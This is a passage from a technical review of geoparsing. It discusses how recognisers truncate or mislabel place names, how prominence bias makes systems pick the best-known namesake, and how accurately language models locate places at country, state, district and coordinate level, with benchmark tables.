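Unusually, the researchers treated "Milan, Naples, and Rome" as one name, so a system that marked three separate cities would fail the exact test even though its output contained everything needed for a map. To reduce the problem, they automatically merged neighbouring names in every system's output. The instructions to the models may have caused further disagreements, because one rule was not to merge several places unless their names jointly described a following noun, and the next was to keep listed places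 together.

The answer key may also favour some systems. To correct an older set of annotations, one person reviewed the differences between it and GPT-4o's list, and a second person then compared the result with the output of the untuned spaCy transformer. A mistake that the old annotations shared with GPT-4o would not have come up in the first review. This may partly explain why GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on exact matches.

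### How the output format changes the errors

Cafferata and colleagues tried both formats with seven language models. With every model, the marked copy raised partial recall and lowered exact precision, the share of marked names that were exactly right. For GPT-4o, recall rose from 0.86 to 0.96 and precision fell from 0.87 to 0.66. The researchers suggest that repeating the text makes a model less likely to skip a name but more likely to mark things that aren't places. They consider missed names the more serious problem when experts review the output, because a reviewer can delete a false alarm but may never notice an omission.

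However, the comparison changed the length of the chunks as well as the format. Models make more copying mistakes as a text gets longer, so the researchers used chunks of 200 to 500 characters for the marked copy and 1,000 to 2,000 for the list. Shorter chunks might have improved recall even without the change of format. They also create more places where a name can be cut.

A list has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show where each name occurred in the text. Suppose a convoy leaves Goma, passes through Bukavu and Kigali, and returns to Goma, and the model lists Goma twice before the other two. A program that works through the list from left to right will match the second "Goma" to the end of the sentence and then find no Bukavu after it. The researchers instead compared all the ways of matching the list to the text in order, allowing some names to be skipped, and kept the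 one that matched the most names. This still fails when a text mentions both "the US Embassy in Nairobi" and organisations "in the US". If the list contains "US" once, the program can't tell which mention that entry refers to.

Asking the model for character positions is a very poor solution. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned eight small open models to recognise names of all kinds in five output formats. On two standard collections, the average F-score was about 92 out of 100 when the models put brackets or tags into a copy of the text, and about 91 when they returned lists without character positions. When the models also had to give the character at which each name started and ended, the average fell to 54. Models are poor at counting characters, but an ordinary program can do it instead.

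After fine-tuning, lists and marked copies differed by only about one point. The much larger differences between GPT-4o's two formats may be partly due to its instructions and the length of the chunks. A marked copy is probably the better format to try first for place names, as long as a program checks that the copy matches the original.

### A test for truncation alone

None of these experiments isolates truncation, and no published test seems to. The gap between exact and partial scores combines truncated names, overlong names and different ways of dividing a list. The cases of St. Paul's Parish and Dar-fur show that truncation happens, but not how often.

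A direct test would be fairly simple, requiring a few hundred names like Kansas City and New London, whose shortened forms are also places. The same system would resolve each name twice from the same article, once with the whole name marked and once with only part of it. The difference in accuracy within 161 km would measure how much accuracy is lost when the recogniser truncates a name. In a third run, the researchers would also delete the unmarked word from the article, to measure the loss when the source itself shortens the name.

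The first two runs would probably differ less for a language model that reads the whole passage than for a program that sends only the marked words to a gazetteer, because the passage still has "City" directly after "Kansas". In the third run, the model would lose most of this advantage unless the rest of the article made clear which place was meant.

### Literal and associative mentions

Even a complete place name can be a poor guide to where something happened. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* distinguishes literal mentions, which refer to the place itself, from associative ones, which only involve it. "Harvests in Australia" is literal, while "the Argentine ambassador" is associative, since the ambassador could be anywhere. When a place name describes another noun, whether the mention is literal usually depends on that noun. A Paris pub is in Paris, but a Paris souvenir may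 be elsewhere. Context also matters, as "Chelsea F.C." normally refers to a football club but refers to a location when someone is walking there.

Of the 2,720 place names in GeoWebNews, Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier classed 53% as literal and 47% as associative. They counted ambiguous cases as literal, so the share of clearly literal names is smaller. The largest associative group, at 14%, was names that stand for something else, as when "Madrid" means a football team. Only about one in ten adjectives referred to the place itself.

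In June 2018, researchers tested six popular recognisers on a deliberately difficult sentence about a man called Milan, "speaking Lebanese with a Syrian of UK origin". Five labelled Milan as a place. Only one gave "Iraqi" the right label in "Iraqi border", where it refers to a location. One sentence is weak evidence, but the results fit the researchers' explanation that these programs relied on a word's usual meaning and largely ignored its context.

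They then trained their own recogniser, which had an F-score of 0.89 when it only had to find the names and 0.78 when it also had to label them as literal or associative. Two linguists who checked a sample of the labels reached about 0.97, so the distinction is clear enough for people to apply consistently. However, the linguists started from existing labels, which probably made agreement easier.

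Language models use context much better, but they still sometimes mistake people's names for places. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on people's names that resemble other things. The models were more likely to label names as locations when they looked like place names than when they were ordinary names.

Deleting associative mentions would be a mistake, however. In the report about the missing teenagers, "Hurricane" is literal when it gives the location of the bridge and associative when it describes the police. "Putnam County" is also associative because it describes a dispatcher, so a filter that kept only literal mentions would remove the only clue to the state. The system should label both kinds and use both to work out which places the names refer to, but propose only the literal ones as possible locations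 of the event.

### False alarms in Europe

Cafferata and colleagues asked their models to return literal mentions only. The false discovery rate, the share of marked names that were wrong even under partial matching, was much higher for Europe than elsewhere. For GPT-5 with a marked copy, it was 0.17 for Africa, 0.21 for Asia, 0.22 for the Americas and 0.73 for Europe. Across the nine systems with published regional results, the European rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.79.

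Europe's false discovery rate was high partly because few of the true literal names were there. They made up less than 2% of the total, or at most about 160 of the 8,000. GPT-5 missed only 2% of European names, so it would have found about 157 of them. At a false discovery rate of 0.73, it would also have returned about 420 wrong ones. The same number of mistakes among the thousands of African and Asian names in these documents would have raised the rate far less.

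The other part is probably that European countries often appear in humanitarian reports as donors, governments and the homes of aid agencies. GPT-5's rate was 0.50 for high-income countries and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the other three income groups, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't count how many of the false alarms were associative mentions, so this remains an inference. Either way, a map made from the results would show a cluster of crises in Europe, most of which happened elsewhere.

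News articles cause similar trouble. Madureira and colleagues describe a German report on the 2024 floods in southern Brazil that also mentions a German dialect spoken there and the region of Germany its speakers came from. A program that locates events by counting place names could easily put the floods in Germany. In another article, the recogniser Stanza marked "italienischen", a form of the German word for "Italian". The look-up returned places in six countries, such as embassies, but none in Italy.

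The choice of recogniser affected the final answer even when the later steps were identical. Depending on the gazetteer and the method for choosing a country, any two of the three recognisers led to different countries for between 11% and 35% of the articles. With the most accurate combination, Flair led to exactly the right country or countries for 71% of articles, compared with 66% for spaCy and 65% for Stanza. Flair also marked the fewest names, about 11,800 compared with more than 14,000 for each of the others. When the country is chosen, a few extra adjectives or stray words for "city" can be enough to outweigh the place where the flood happened.

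## Choosing among places that share a name: why the best-known one wins

Once a system has the whole name and a list of places it might refer to, it chooses one based on how often the name refers to each place in general and how well each place fits the surrounding text. Prominence bias occurs when the system gives too much weight to general frequency.

### Prior odds and clues

Suppose that "Paris" means the French capital 200 times for every time it means the town in Texas. Before anyone reads the rest of an article, the odds of Texas are then 1 to 200. These are the prior odds. Each clue in the article multiplies them by its strength, meaning how many times likelier the clue is if the article is about Texas:

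odds of Texas = prior odds × strength of first clue × strength of second clue × …

If the article mentions a sheriff, and sheriffs are 50 times more likely to appear in articles about Paris, Texas, than in articles about Paris, France, the odds in favor of Texas become 50 to 200, or 1 to 4. A second clue of the same strength makes Texas the more likely location.

| Clues pointing to Texas | Odds, Texas to France | Probability of Texas |
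|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| one | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| two | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |

After one clue, France is still the better answer, although many readers would feel sure of Texas from the mention of a sheriff alone. If they are right to feel sure, that clue favors Texas by much more than 50 to 1.

The second clue has its full effect only if it is independent of the first. A mention of deputies hardly is, because reports that mention a sheriff often mention deputies too. If the reader already knows about the sheriff, and a mention of deputies is only twice as likely when the place is in Texas, the probability of Texas rises from 20% to 33% instead of 93%.

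Prior odds are often much less extreme than this. Hurricane, Utah, has about 2.9 times as many people as Hurricane, West Virginia. If people write about the two towns in proportion to their populations, a clue that is only ten times as likely to appear in text about the West Virginia town makes that town 78% likely. A rule that picks the most populous candidate still chooses Utah, because it uses only which town is larger and not by how much.

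Words other than place names can also be clues to location. In their 2022 survey, Hu and colleagues describe systems that assume words such as "howdy" and "phillies" point to particular regions. Another system learned which words in a news article distinguish Portland, Oregon, from Portland, Maine.

### When the best-known place is the right answer

If the text gives no clue about which place is meant, the best-known one is the best guess. A system that assigned half of such mentions of Paris to Texas would be wrong far more often than one that always chose France.

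A system that always picks the best-known place makes all its errors on the lesser-known ones. If "Paris" refers to the French city 200 times for every time it refers to the one in Texas, answering France every time is right 99.5% of the time but wrong for every event in Paris, Texas. That may not matter for a world map of news, but it makes the system useless to anyone following tornado damage in Texas.

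The prior also has to suit the source. In the *Paris News*, the Texas newspaper in the LGL collection, "Paris" presumably means the local town most of the time. Suppose it means the town 50 times as often as the French capital. The general odds of 200 to 1 for France are then wrong by a factor of 10,000, and two clues of strength 50 correct for a factor of only 2,500. Telling the system where the newspaper is published is a much easier fix than relying on more clues.

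A system can therefore choose the wrong place because its prior doesn't suit the text or because it gives the clues too little weight. The output looks the same in both cases. Information about the source helps with an unsuitable prior, but does little if the system overlooks a plain statement in the text.

### Where each system gets its prior

Rule-based systems usually use population as the prior. One system in the 2022 survey, built to find places in biomedical papers, first checked the country or state given in a linked genetic database, then chose the most populous candidate if that didn't identify the place. Another chose the candidate that appeared most often in its training examples and used population for names that weren't in them. A third, for tweets, used population to break ties.

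CamCoder's model receives the words around the name and a map on which each candidate place's weight depends on its population. Nominatim returns a list of places without disambiguating them, and researchers who use it as a baseline take the first.

Entity linkers usually rely on Wikipedia instead. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) measures how common an entity is by counting links to its article from other Wikipedia pages. Linkers such as GENRE and BLINK don't need an explicit count, because they learned from about nine million Wikipedia examples, in which places with more links appear more often.

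A language model's prior comes from its training text and can't be looked up in a table. Horde-Vo and colleagues note that people mention Sydney more often with distant Melbourne than with Canada Bay, one of its own suburbs. A model trained on such text learns which names usually appear together, as well as what "Sydney" usually means. A small neighbouring place can therefore be a weak clue for the model, even though it would show anyone with a map which place is meant.

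Models default to certain countries even when a question names no place. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions that don't specify a country, and found that they often answered for the United States or for the most populous country where the question's language is spoken. The American default was strongest in questions about government, infrastructure and language. It was mostly absent from questions about sports, retirement and other parts of daily life, where models favoured the most populous country most heavily. Their answers rarely mentioned this assumption, so a user could easily miss it.

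These priors can point to different places. Cambridge, Ontario, has more people than Cambridge, Massachusetts, but the American city is much better known because of Harvard and MIT. A population rule would choose the Canadian city of the two, while a language model would almost certainly choose the American one.

### What population alone can achieve

In *Toponym resolution leveraging lightweight and open-source large language models and geo-knowledge*, Hu, Kersten and colleagues (2024) compared simple baselines with their fine-tuned language models on seven collections. One baseline always took the most populous GeoNames candidate, and another sent the bare name to the ArcGIS geocoder. The table gives accuracy within 161 km.

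| Collection | Most populous candidate | ArcGIS | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| GeoCorpora (tweets) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| GeoWebNews | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 19th-century English newspapers | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| War of the Rebellion (WOTR) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Lake District writing | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| WikToR | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

A program that never reads the article gets 72% of the names in TR-News right, so a system that scores 75% there has shown very little ability to use context. The program would probably do better on ordinary news if the scoring included easy names such as China and Canada.

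WikToR is a much better check on this rule. Because so many of its articles share names, a system that always gives the same answer for a name can be right about at most 38% of them. The population rule scored even lower. Missing population figures may explain part of that, and larger places with the same name but no article in the collection may also contribute.

### Famous entities that hide lesser ones

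Two experiments from 2021 examined the problem for names of all kinds. Provatorova and colleagues built a test called ShadowLink, in which a well-known entity "overshadows" a lesser-known one with the same name. For example, the basketball player Michael Jordan overshadows the scientist Michael Jordan. For each of 904 names, they chose the entity with the most Wikipedia links and one with fewer. They collected passages of about 29 words on each entity from web pages outside Wikipedia, then replaced the full name with the shared form, so "John Smith" might become "Smith".

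Two people read a sample of 91 passages and found enough information in 85% of them to decide which entity was meant. On those passages, they did equally well with famous and lesser-known entities, whereas the linkers' F-scores differed between the two groups.

| | Famous entity | Overshadowed entity | Obscure entity, mostly with a name of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.96 | not tested |
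| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 |

GENRE handled obscure entities well when hardly anything else had the same name, but its score fell sharply when an entity was both lesser-known and ambiguous. A test that only compares famous places with obscure ones can therefore miss prominence bias completely.

The researchers also wrote sentences with no useful clue, such as one saying that something "reminded me of" the name, to find each linker's default answer. When GENRE got an overshadowed entity wrong, it gave its default answer about 59% of the time. The figure was about 65% for REL and 67% for WAT, another linker, but only 34% for AIDA. The paper concludes that most errors come from priors, which holds for three of these four systems.

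However, the default was often not the entity with the most links. Even on passages about the most-linked entities, GENRE's default was wrong about twice as often as it was right. Link counts, like populations, are only a rough guide to a particular model's prior.

ShadowLink covers far more than places, and its shortened names make it harder than most real text, so its scores don't measure how well these systems place events. In the comparison of geoparsing methods, GENRE placed 78% of names within 161 km, three times its score on ShadowLink's overshadowed entities.

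Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, studied programs that fetch a document before another program answers a question from it. Their AmbER sets contain questions about entities that share a name. One question is which battle Abe Lincoln fought in, meaning the president, and another is which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, meaning a trombonist. A program that always fetches the president's article gets the first question right, so a program has to get both right to show that it can distinguish between the two men.

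The best retriever ranked the right article first for 77% of questions about the most-viewed person with a given name, but for only 59% of questions about other people with that name. This gap grew with the difference in page views, as expected from the prior odds. The retriever got every question right in only 36% of the sets.

A simple word-matching program showed the same tendency, with 28% for the best-known people and 7% for the rest, although nobody had trained it on anything that would give it a prior. The researchers suggest this happened because famous people have longer articles, which contain more words to match.

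When the researchers supplied the right article, most of the difference disappeared. For entities other than people, the program that read the article and answered the question scored 0.85 on the best-known ones and 0.82 on the others. This suggests the main difficulty was finding the lesser-known entity. However, questions about cities made up only 0.24% of this group, so the result may not apply to place names.

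### GPT-4 and a man who never left Ohio

The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide and maps the places it mentions, tested GPT-4 on similar sentences. The tests probably date from the winter of 2023–24, because a companion GDELT test includes Gemini Pro, which Google released in December 2023. By GDELT's count, 40% of places in the United States share their name with another place in the country, compared with 9.7% in the United Kingdom.

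The post on shared names in the GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* opens with Urbana, a name 11 American cities share, but its test uses Champaign. GPT-4 had to list the places in a short text and give each one's state and coordinates.

| What the text said, in order | Where GPT-4 put Champaign |
|---|---|
| He went to school in Champaign | Illinois |
| He went to school in Champaign, near Plumwood (in Ohio) | Illinois |
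| He spent his whole life in Ohio; school in Champaign | Illinois |
| He was born and died in Ohio and never left the state; school in Champaign | Ohio |
| The same two sentences in reverse order | Illinois |
| He never left Ohio; school in Champaign | Illinois |
| The same text, with instructions to reason about each place's state | Ohio |
| The Plumwood text, with those instructions | Illinois |

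The first answer is reasonable, since nothing in that text points to Ohio. But the statement that a man never left Ohio should outweigh any prior in favor of the city in Illinois, however well known that city is. GPT-4 must have given the clue too little weight in those rows. It did better when the instructions drew attention to states.

Choosing the right Champaign in the Plumwood example requires knowing distances. According to GDELT, the Champaign in Ohio is 24 miles from Plumwood and the one in Illinois is 276 miles away. GPT-4 correctly placed Plumwood in Ohio but didn't use that to place Champaign. The GDELT Project attributes the error to places rarely appearing together in training text, which is consistent with what Horde-Vo and colleagues say about Sydney and its suburb.

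These tests all use one place name, and GDELT shows most of the wordings only once. "Went to school" is a clue for Illinois, because Champaign has a large university. GDELT also describes the Ohio place as a city, while GPT-4's answers that chose Ohio gave the coordinates of Champaign County. The tests are good evidence that GPT-4's answers could change with the wording and order of the sentences, but they don't measure how often this happened in real news, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

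### The case that the bias is gone

In 2024 Hu and colleagues argued that their fine-tuned Mistral model, which writes a full place reference for geocoders to look up, had effectively dealt with population bias. One reason they give is its accuracy on collections where population rules do poorly. On WOTR, for example, it scored 0.81 and the population rule scored 0.43, so using the text clearly helped a great deal.

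For a more direct check, the researchers sorted names into 11 groups by the population of the correct place. Accuracy within 161 km was above 0.8 in every group, and about 0.85 both for places with fewer than 5,000 people and for those with 5 to 10 million. A system that favours large places should do better as population rises, so they conclude that theirs isn't biased towards large populations.

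The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The analysis doesn't separate villages with unique names from those that share a name with a more famous place, and only the latter can be mistaken for their namesakes. Suppose that 80% of the names in the smallest group have no larger namesake, and the system gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the rest. Its accuracy for the whole group would still be 85%. ShadowLink showed a difference of this kind, which a chart of accuracy by population would have hidden.

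The score for the large places is also surprisingly low. Few places with 5 to 10 million people have a larger namesake, so a system should get nearly all of them right. Some are probably whole countries or states, such as Finland or Arizona, where two reasonable choices for the place's location can be more than 161 km apart. If so, the scores are equal for different reasons, because large places fail due to how the test measures distance and small ones fail because the system chose the wrong place.

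The groups also leave out some of the most useful cases. They include only names with a GeoNames number and a recorded population, which rules out rivers, roads, prisons and any hamlets for which GeoNames has no population. Names from WikToR and the newspaper collection were probably left out too, because both link to Wikipedia.

### What the texts gave away and the distance forgave

The paper attributes the fine-tuned model's best score, 0.98 on WikToR, largely to the articles naming the larger unit that contains each place. A clue that strong would overcome almost any prior, so the score doesn't show how the model performs when the clues are weaker.

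The model can sometimes resolve a place name correctly even when the text doesn't state the larger places that contain it. It did so for "OleMiss", a nickname of the University of Mississippi. But that example relies on the model's knowledge of a famous institution, so it doesn't show that the model can choose a lesser-known place over a famous one with the same name.

The 161 km distance limit makes the task much easier on the Lake District collection. From Ambleside, in the middle of the district, that distance extends beyond Manchester and Leeds. A model that recognises which region the text is about can place a village almost anywhere in northern England and still be scored as correct. The model's score of 0.89 is evidence that it avoided distant namesakes, which the population rule often failed to do, but not that it found the right village.

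The limit also hides wrong choices between neighbours, such as the two Kansas Cities. In one of the paper's examples, the model put Dean Woods Road in Metcalfe County, Kentucky, when it is in Adair County. A geocoder still found a point near the road, so an incorrect reference can count as a correct answer. Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, object to distance scores because such scores mix the model's choice with the geocoder's behaviour. They propose checking the country and the smaller containing units directly.

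Hu and colleagues also report that the model sometimes invents references, mostly for less prominent places. It put Kirikiri Prison in Auckland, New Zealand, about 16,500 km from its actual location in Lagos, Nigeria. It also put Bellamy, a community in Alabama, about 1,200 km away in Jefferson County, West Virginia.

In these errors, the model described places that don't exist, rather than picking a better-known namesake, as when it chooses Paris, France, over Paris, Texas. It had apparently learned too little about the right place and generated something plausible instead. Lesser-known places therefore have a second disadvantage, which a better-balanced prior wouldn't remove. Giving the model a list of real candidates, as the researchers suggest, might remove it.

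### Evidence from newer models

The closest recent test of popularity uses multiple-choice questions rather than place names in text. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only how well known the wrong answers were, measured by Wikipedia page views. They describe the model's probability for each answer as a popularity prior multiplied by a belief that doesn't depend on popularity, which is the same arithmetic as in the Paris example.

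The table shows the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly in the two extreme versions of one set of 874 questions.

| Model | Correct answer is the best-known option | Correct answer is the least-known option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 31.1% |

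The two larger models lost about nine points when every wrong answer was better known than the right one, while the three small models lost none. The researchers suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

The paper puts more weight on a strong link between choosing a popular option and being wrong. But in the second version of the questions, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so any error produces that link. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests that popularity still affected leading models from 2025, though much less than it affected the entity linkers of 2021.

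Abdallah and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by estimating the popularity prior and dividing it out of the model's probabilities. This improved all 22 open models they tested, by as much as 54 percentage points. The gains were largest when popular wrong answers strongly biased the models, and in the most extreme version of the test, any penalty on popularity favours the right answer. The method also needs the probability of each option, which most commercial services don't reveal. For place names, removing the general prior would not be enough, because the system would still need a prior suited to the newspaper or agency that wrote the text.

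*Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) reports a test closer to geoparsing, using descriptions of places in New Zealand. When both models were given the same instructions to reason step by step, the average error was 374 km for GPT-4o and 159 km for GPT-5. GPT-5's typical error was about 7 km, so a few very large errors must have raised its average. Confusing places that share a name could produce errors that large, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether it did.

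No published test seems to have directly measured prominence bias in place names with the frontier models of 2026. ShadowLink and AmbER provide most of the design for one. Researchers would need several hundred pairs of places that share a name, with a news passage about each place that doesn't state the country, state or county. They would sort the pairs by how much better known one place is, and count how often a model identifies the right place in both passages. A sentence without clues would show which place the model assumes by default for each name. Adding clues one at a time, in different orders, would then show how much evidence it takes to change that default.

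## Asking the model alone: country, district or coordinates

The simplest way to use a language model for resolution is to give it the text with the place name marked, without a gazetteer or search tool, and ask where the place is. For "Hurricane" in the report about the missing teenagers, a user could ask for the country, state, county or coordinates. "United States" would almost certainly be right, but it is too broad to locate the bridge. Finer answers are more useful but harder to get right, partly because there are many more possibilities. The gazetteer that Horde-Vo and colleagues built has 263 countries, 3,661 states and provinces, and 47,217 units at the level below.

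### Nine models on local news

Welscher and colleagues asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the country, state and district of 4,381 place names from LGL. A district here is the second level below the country, such as an American county. The researchers found the correct answers by locating each name's GeoNames coordinates on GADM, a worldwide map of administrative boundaries. Each model received the whole article with one name marked, and filled in separate fields for the name, country, state and district.

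The models came from the Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and had 3 to 42 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table compares the best F-score at each level with the score of the largest model, Phi-3.5-MoE. Each percentage is the share of correct answers that the F-score implies.

| Level | Best F-score | Share correct | Largest model's F-score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
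| Country | 0.99 (Phi4-14B) | 98% | 0.75 | 60% |
| State or province | 0.92 (Magistral-24B) | 85% | 0.66 | 49% |
| District | 0.87 (Phi4-14B) | 77% | 0.58 | 41% |

The share is lower than the F-score because of how the researchers counted errors. A wrong answer lowered only precision, and a blank lowered only recall, so each error counted once while each correct answer counted twice:

F-score = (2 × correct) ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + blank)

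If a model gets 77 districts right out of 100 and the other 23 are wrong or blank, its F-score is 154 ÷ 177, or 0.87. That looks better than 77% correct. The mid-sized models had an average F-score of 0.81 for districts, which is equivalent to about 68% correct.

About three-quarters of these names are American, so a program that always answered "United States" would get a country F-score of roughly 0.85. Eight of the nine models scored above 0.90, but the largest model scored well below 0.85. It probably had trouble with the instructions or the output format, so its score is poor evidence about its knowledge of geography.

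The test is also weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because Phi-3.5-MoE is from an older generation than Phi4-14B and is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each word. The test included no frontier models, so it shows more about how accuracy falls from country to district than about what the best current models can do.

### What counted as a miss

Welscher and colleagues also list the places the models missed most often. The miss rate for Gaza was 82% at state level and 84% at district level. For Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, it was 77% and 82%. The highest rate, 90%, was for names in the Georgian district of Gori. The researchers suggest that models confused the country of Georgia with the American state.

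Their scoring rules make that explanation doubtful. They counted a miss only when the model left blank a field that should have had an answer. If a model had placed Gori in a county of the American state, the wrong district would have counted as a false positive and would not appear in the list. Confusing the two Georgias could still cause a blank if the model chose the American state and then didn't produce a county, but only the models' answers would show whether that happened.

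A simpler explanation is that Gori is the name of both the town and its district. After writing "Gori" in the name field, a model may not have repeated it under "district". Most of the other frequently missed districts also contain a city of the same name, including Jerusalem, Gaza, Tbilisi, Greenville, Lancaster and Hartford. The same kind of omission could explain the list of missed countries, which has Iraq and Iran at the top. When an article mentions Iran, a model could easily enter "Iran" as the name and leave the country field empty. Disputed borders may have added to the blanks for Gaza and Jerusalem.

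The published miss rates are probably too high. Welscher and colleagues describe the number of misses for each place as an average over the models, but nine whole numbers can't average 22.50, as reported for Gori, or 9.40, as reported for Greenville. Greenville's average fits 47 misses from five models. If the other four models had none, the average for all nine would be 5.2 misses out of 15 names, a rate of 35% instead of the published 63%.

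At country level, every average is a whole number or a half, which suggests that only one or two models produced the blanks. Iran's published miss rate of 58% may reflect the weakest model rather than a difficulty shared by all nine. The better models' near-perfect country scores are consistent with this.

### Lenient name matching

The scores also depend on how the researchers compared names. GADM lists a county as "Clay" where a model may write "Clay County", so they accepted any pair with a similarity of at least 50 out of 100. In their two examples, "Clay County" and "Clay" score 53, and "Hillsborough" and "Manchester" score 18. These scores fit a common formula, which doubles the number of characters that match in order and divides by the total number of characters in both names.

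By that formula, however, several wrong answers would count as correct:

| Model's answer | Right answer | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay County | Clay | 53 | accepted |
| Virginia | West Virginia | 76 | accepted |
| North Carolina | South Carolina | 86 | accepted |
| Iraq | Iran | 75 | accepted |
| Lee County | Lee | 46 | rejected |

A model that put Hurricane in Virginia would get full credit for the state, while one that correctly answered "Lee County" would lose a point. The researchers leave testing the threshold to future work. It would be safer to remove words such as "County" and then require an exact match with the name or a listed alternative spelling.

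"District" also means different things in different countries. Horde-Vo and colleagues note that GADM's second level is a department in France and a local government area in Australia. A model can locate a town correctly and still name a unit from the wrong level, so some of the drop in accuracy from country to district comes from confusion between administrative levels. This confusion should matter much less in the United States, where the second level is nearly always the county.

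### Coordinates from memory

A model will usually give coordinates when asked, but they may be less precise than they look. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the position of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. The typical error was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini.

The request specified six decimal places, a precision of about 11 cm. An error of 300 m affects the third decimal, so the digits after it were meaningless. A system that stores such answers should round them, or users may mistake the extra digits for accuracy.

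Gemini's answers had a north–south spread of only about 19 m, but they centred on a point 316 m too far north. GPT-4o's had a spread of about 153 m, around a point 214 m too far north. Asking Gemini several times and checking that the answers agreed would therefore not have revealed the error. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks north of the column shifted the estimates towards them, which is plausible but hard to establish from one monument.

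The column was an easy case, since it is well known and the question named both the city and the country. Other tests gave models less famous places or less information:

| What the models had to locate | What they received | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 43 colonial land grants in Virginia | a long description, with the region known | 23–50 km |
| 1,000 places from Wikipedia | a description of the place without its name | 69–120 km |
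| The same 1,000 places | the name and the country | 215–326 km |

The land grants come from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*. The best single model, OpenAI's o3, placed 30% of the grants within 10 km and had an average error of 23 km. A program that returned the middle of the county named in the text had an average error of 80 km, so o3 must have used the rivers, paths and neighbours in the descriptions. When the researcher combined five answers from o3, hiding the landowners' names hardly changed the result, so the model probably wasn't recalling particular grants.

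The Wikipedia places come from *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025), which tested three open models with 70 to 405 billion parameters. Even with the country supplied, the average error was more than 200 km. Part of that average may come from names shared by several places in one country, or from a few very large errors.

The models located places much more accurately from a description such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", without the place's name, than from the name and country. When asked for a rectangle around the place, the largest model had an average error of 69 km with the description and 264 km with the name and country. For little-known places, the names of nearby towns can evidently help more than the place's own name, which is a good reason to send the model the whole article and not just the marked words.

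### From coordinates back to places

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), the newest broad test, reverses the task by giving models a city's coordinates and asking them to name the city. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers had the right country, 26–73% had the right state or province, and only 1–23% had the right city. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on cities, with 23% correct, and got the country right 97% of the time.

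The city scoring is strict. At one test point, the expected answer is Canidelo, a suburb in Vila Nova de Gaia, Portugal, so a model that answered neighbouring Porto would get no credit despite being close. The models also couldn't use tools or reason step by step before answering. But strict scoring is a much less likely explanation for the drop in scores from country to state, and that drop matches what Welscher and colleagues found when they gave models place names.

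Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which Austrian state each of 840 grid points was in. Even with only nine states to choose from, GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. GPT-4o gave the correct state for fewer than half of the points in the state of Salzburg.

Most of these questions show how well a model knows the map, without testing whether it can choose between places that share a name. Three results from GPSBench come closer:

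- In one task, the models received a shared name and a pair of coordinates, such as "Nawābganj" and a point in India, and had to choose the right country. Average accuracy was above 95%, but the coordinates give the answer away to any model with a rough idea of where countries are.
- In another, they received a city's name and its latitude and had to give the longitude. One question was about a San Diego at 10.3° north, which can't be the one in California. On average, only 8% of answers were within 0.1 degrees, or about 11 km, and the best model managed 12%.
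- When a question mentioned Rye in Australia, a model took it for the English town and went on to answer incorrectly.

Truong and colleagues conclude from the longitude test that the models haven't memorised databases such as GeoNames. A model can often identify a place by town, state and country far better than by coordinates. Asking for those names is therefore more reliable, and an ordinary program can then look up the coordinates.

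No published test of the frontier models of late 2026 seems to cover this whole range of questions. These models can probably locate more places than the models tested here, but it is unknown how much the gap between country-level and district-level accuracy has narrowed.

### Whether the wording of the request helps

*Toponym Resolution: Will prompt engineering change expectations?* (Anuradha, Sumanathilaka and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of prompting GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to label what kind of place a name referred to in transcribed interviews with Holocaust survivors. "Auschwitz", for instance, can mean the town or the camp. Despite the paper's title, the models didn't have to say where the places were.

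The researchers first gave the models only instructions and definitions of the labels. They then added labelled sentences, up to about five per category, each containing the same name as the sentence to be labelled. The table gives the F-scores.

| Kind of place | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o, with examples | Llama 3, instructions only | Llama 3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City or country | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
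| Other location | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Camp | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ghetto | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
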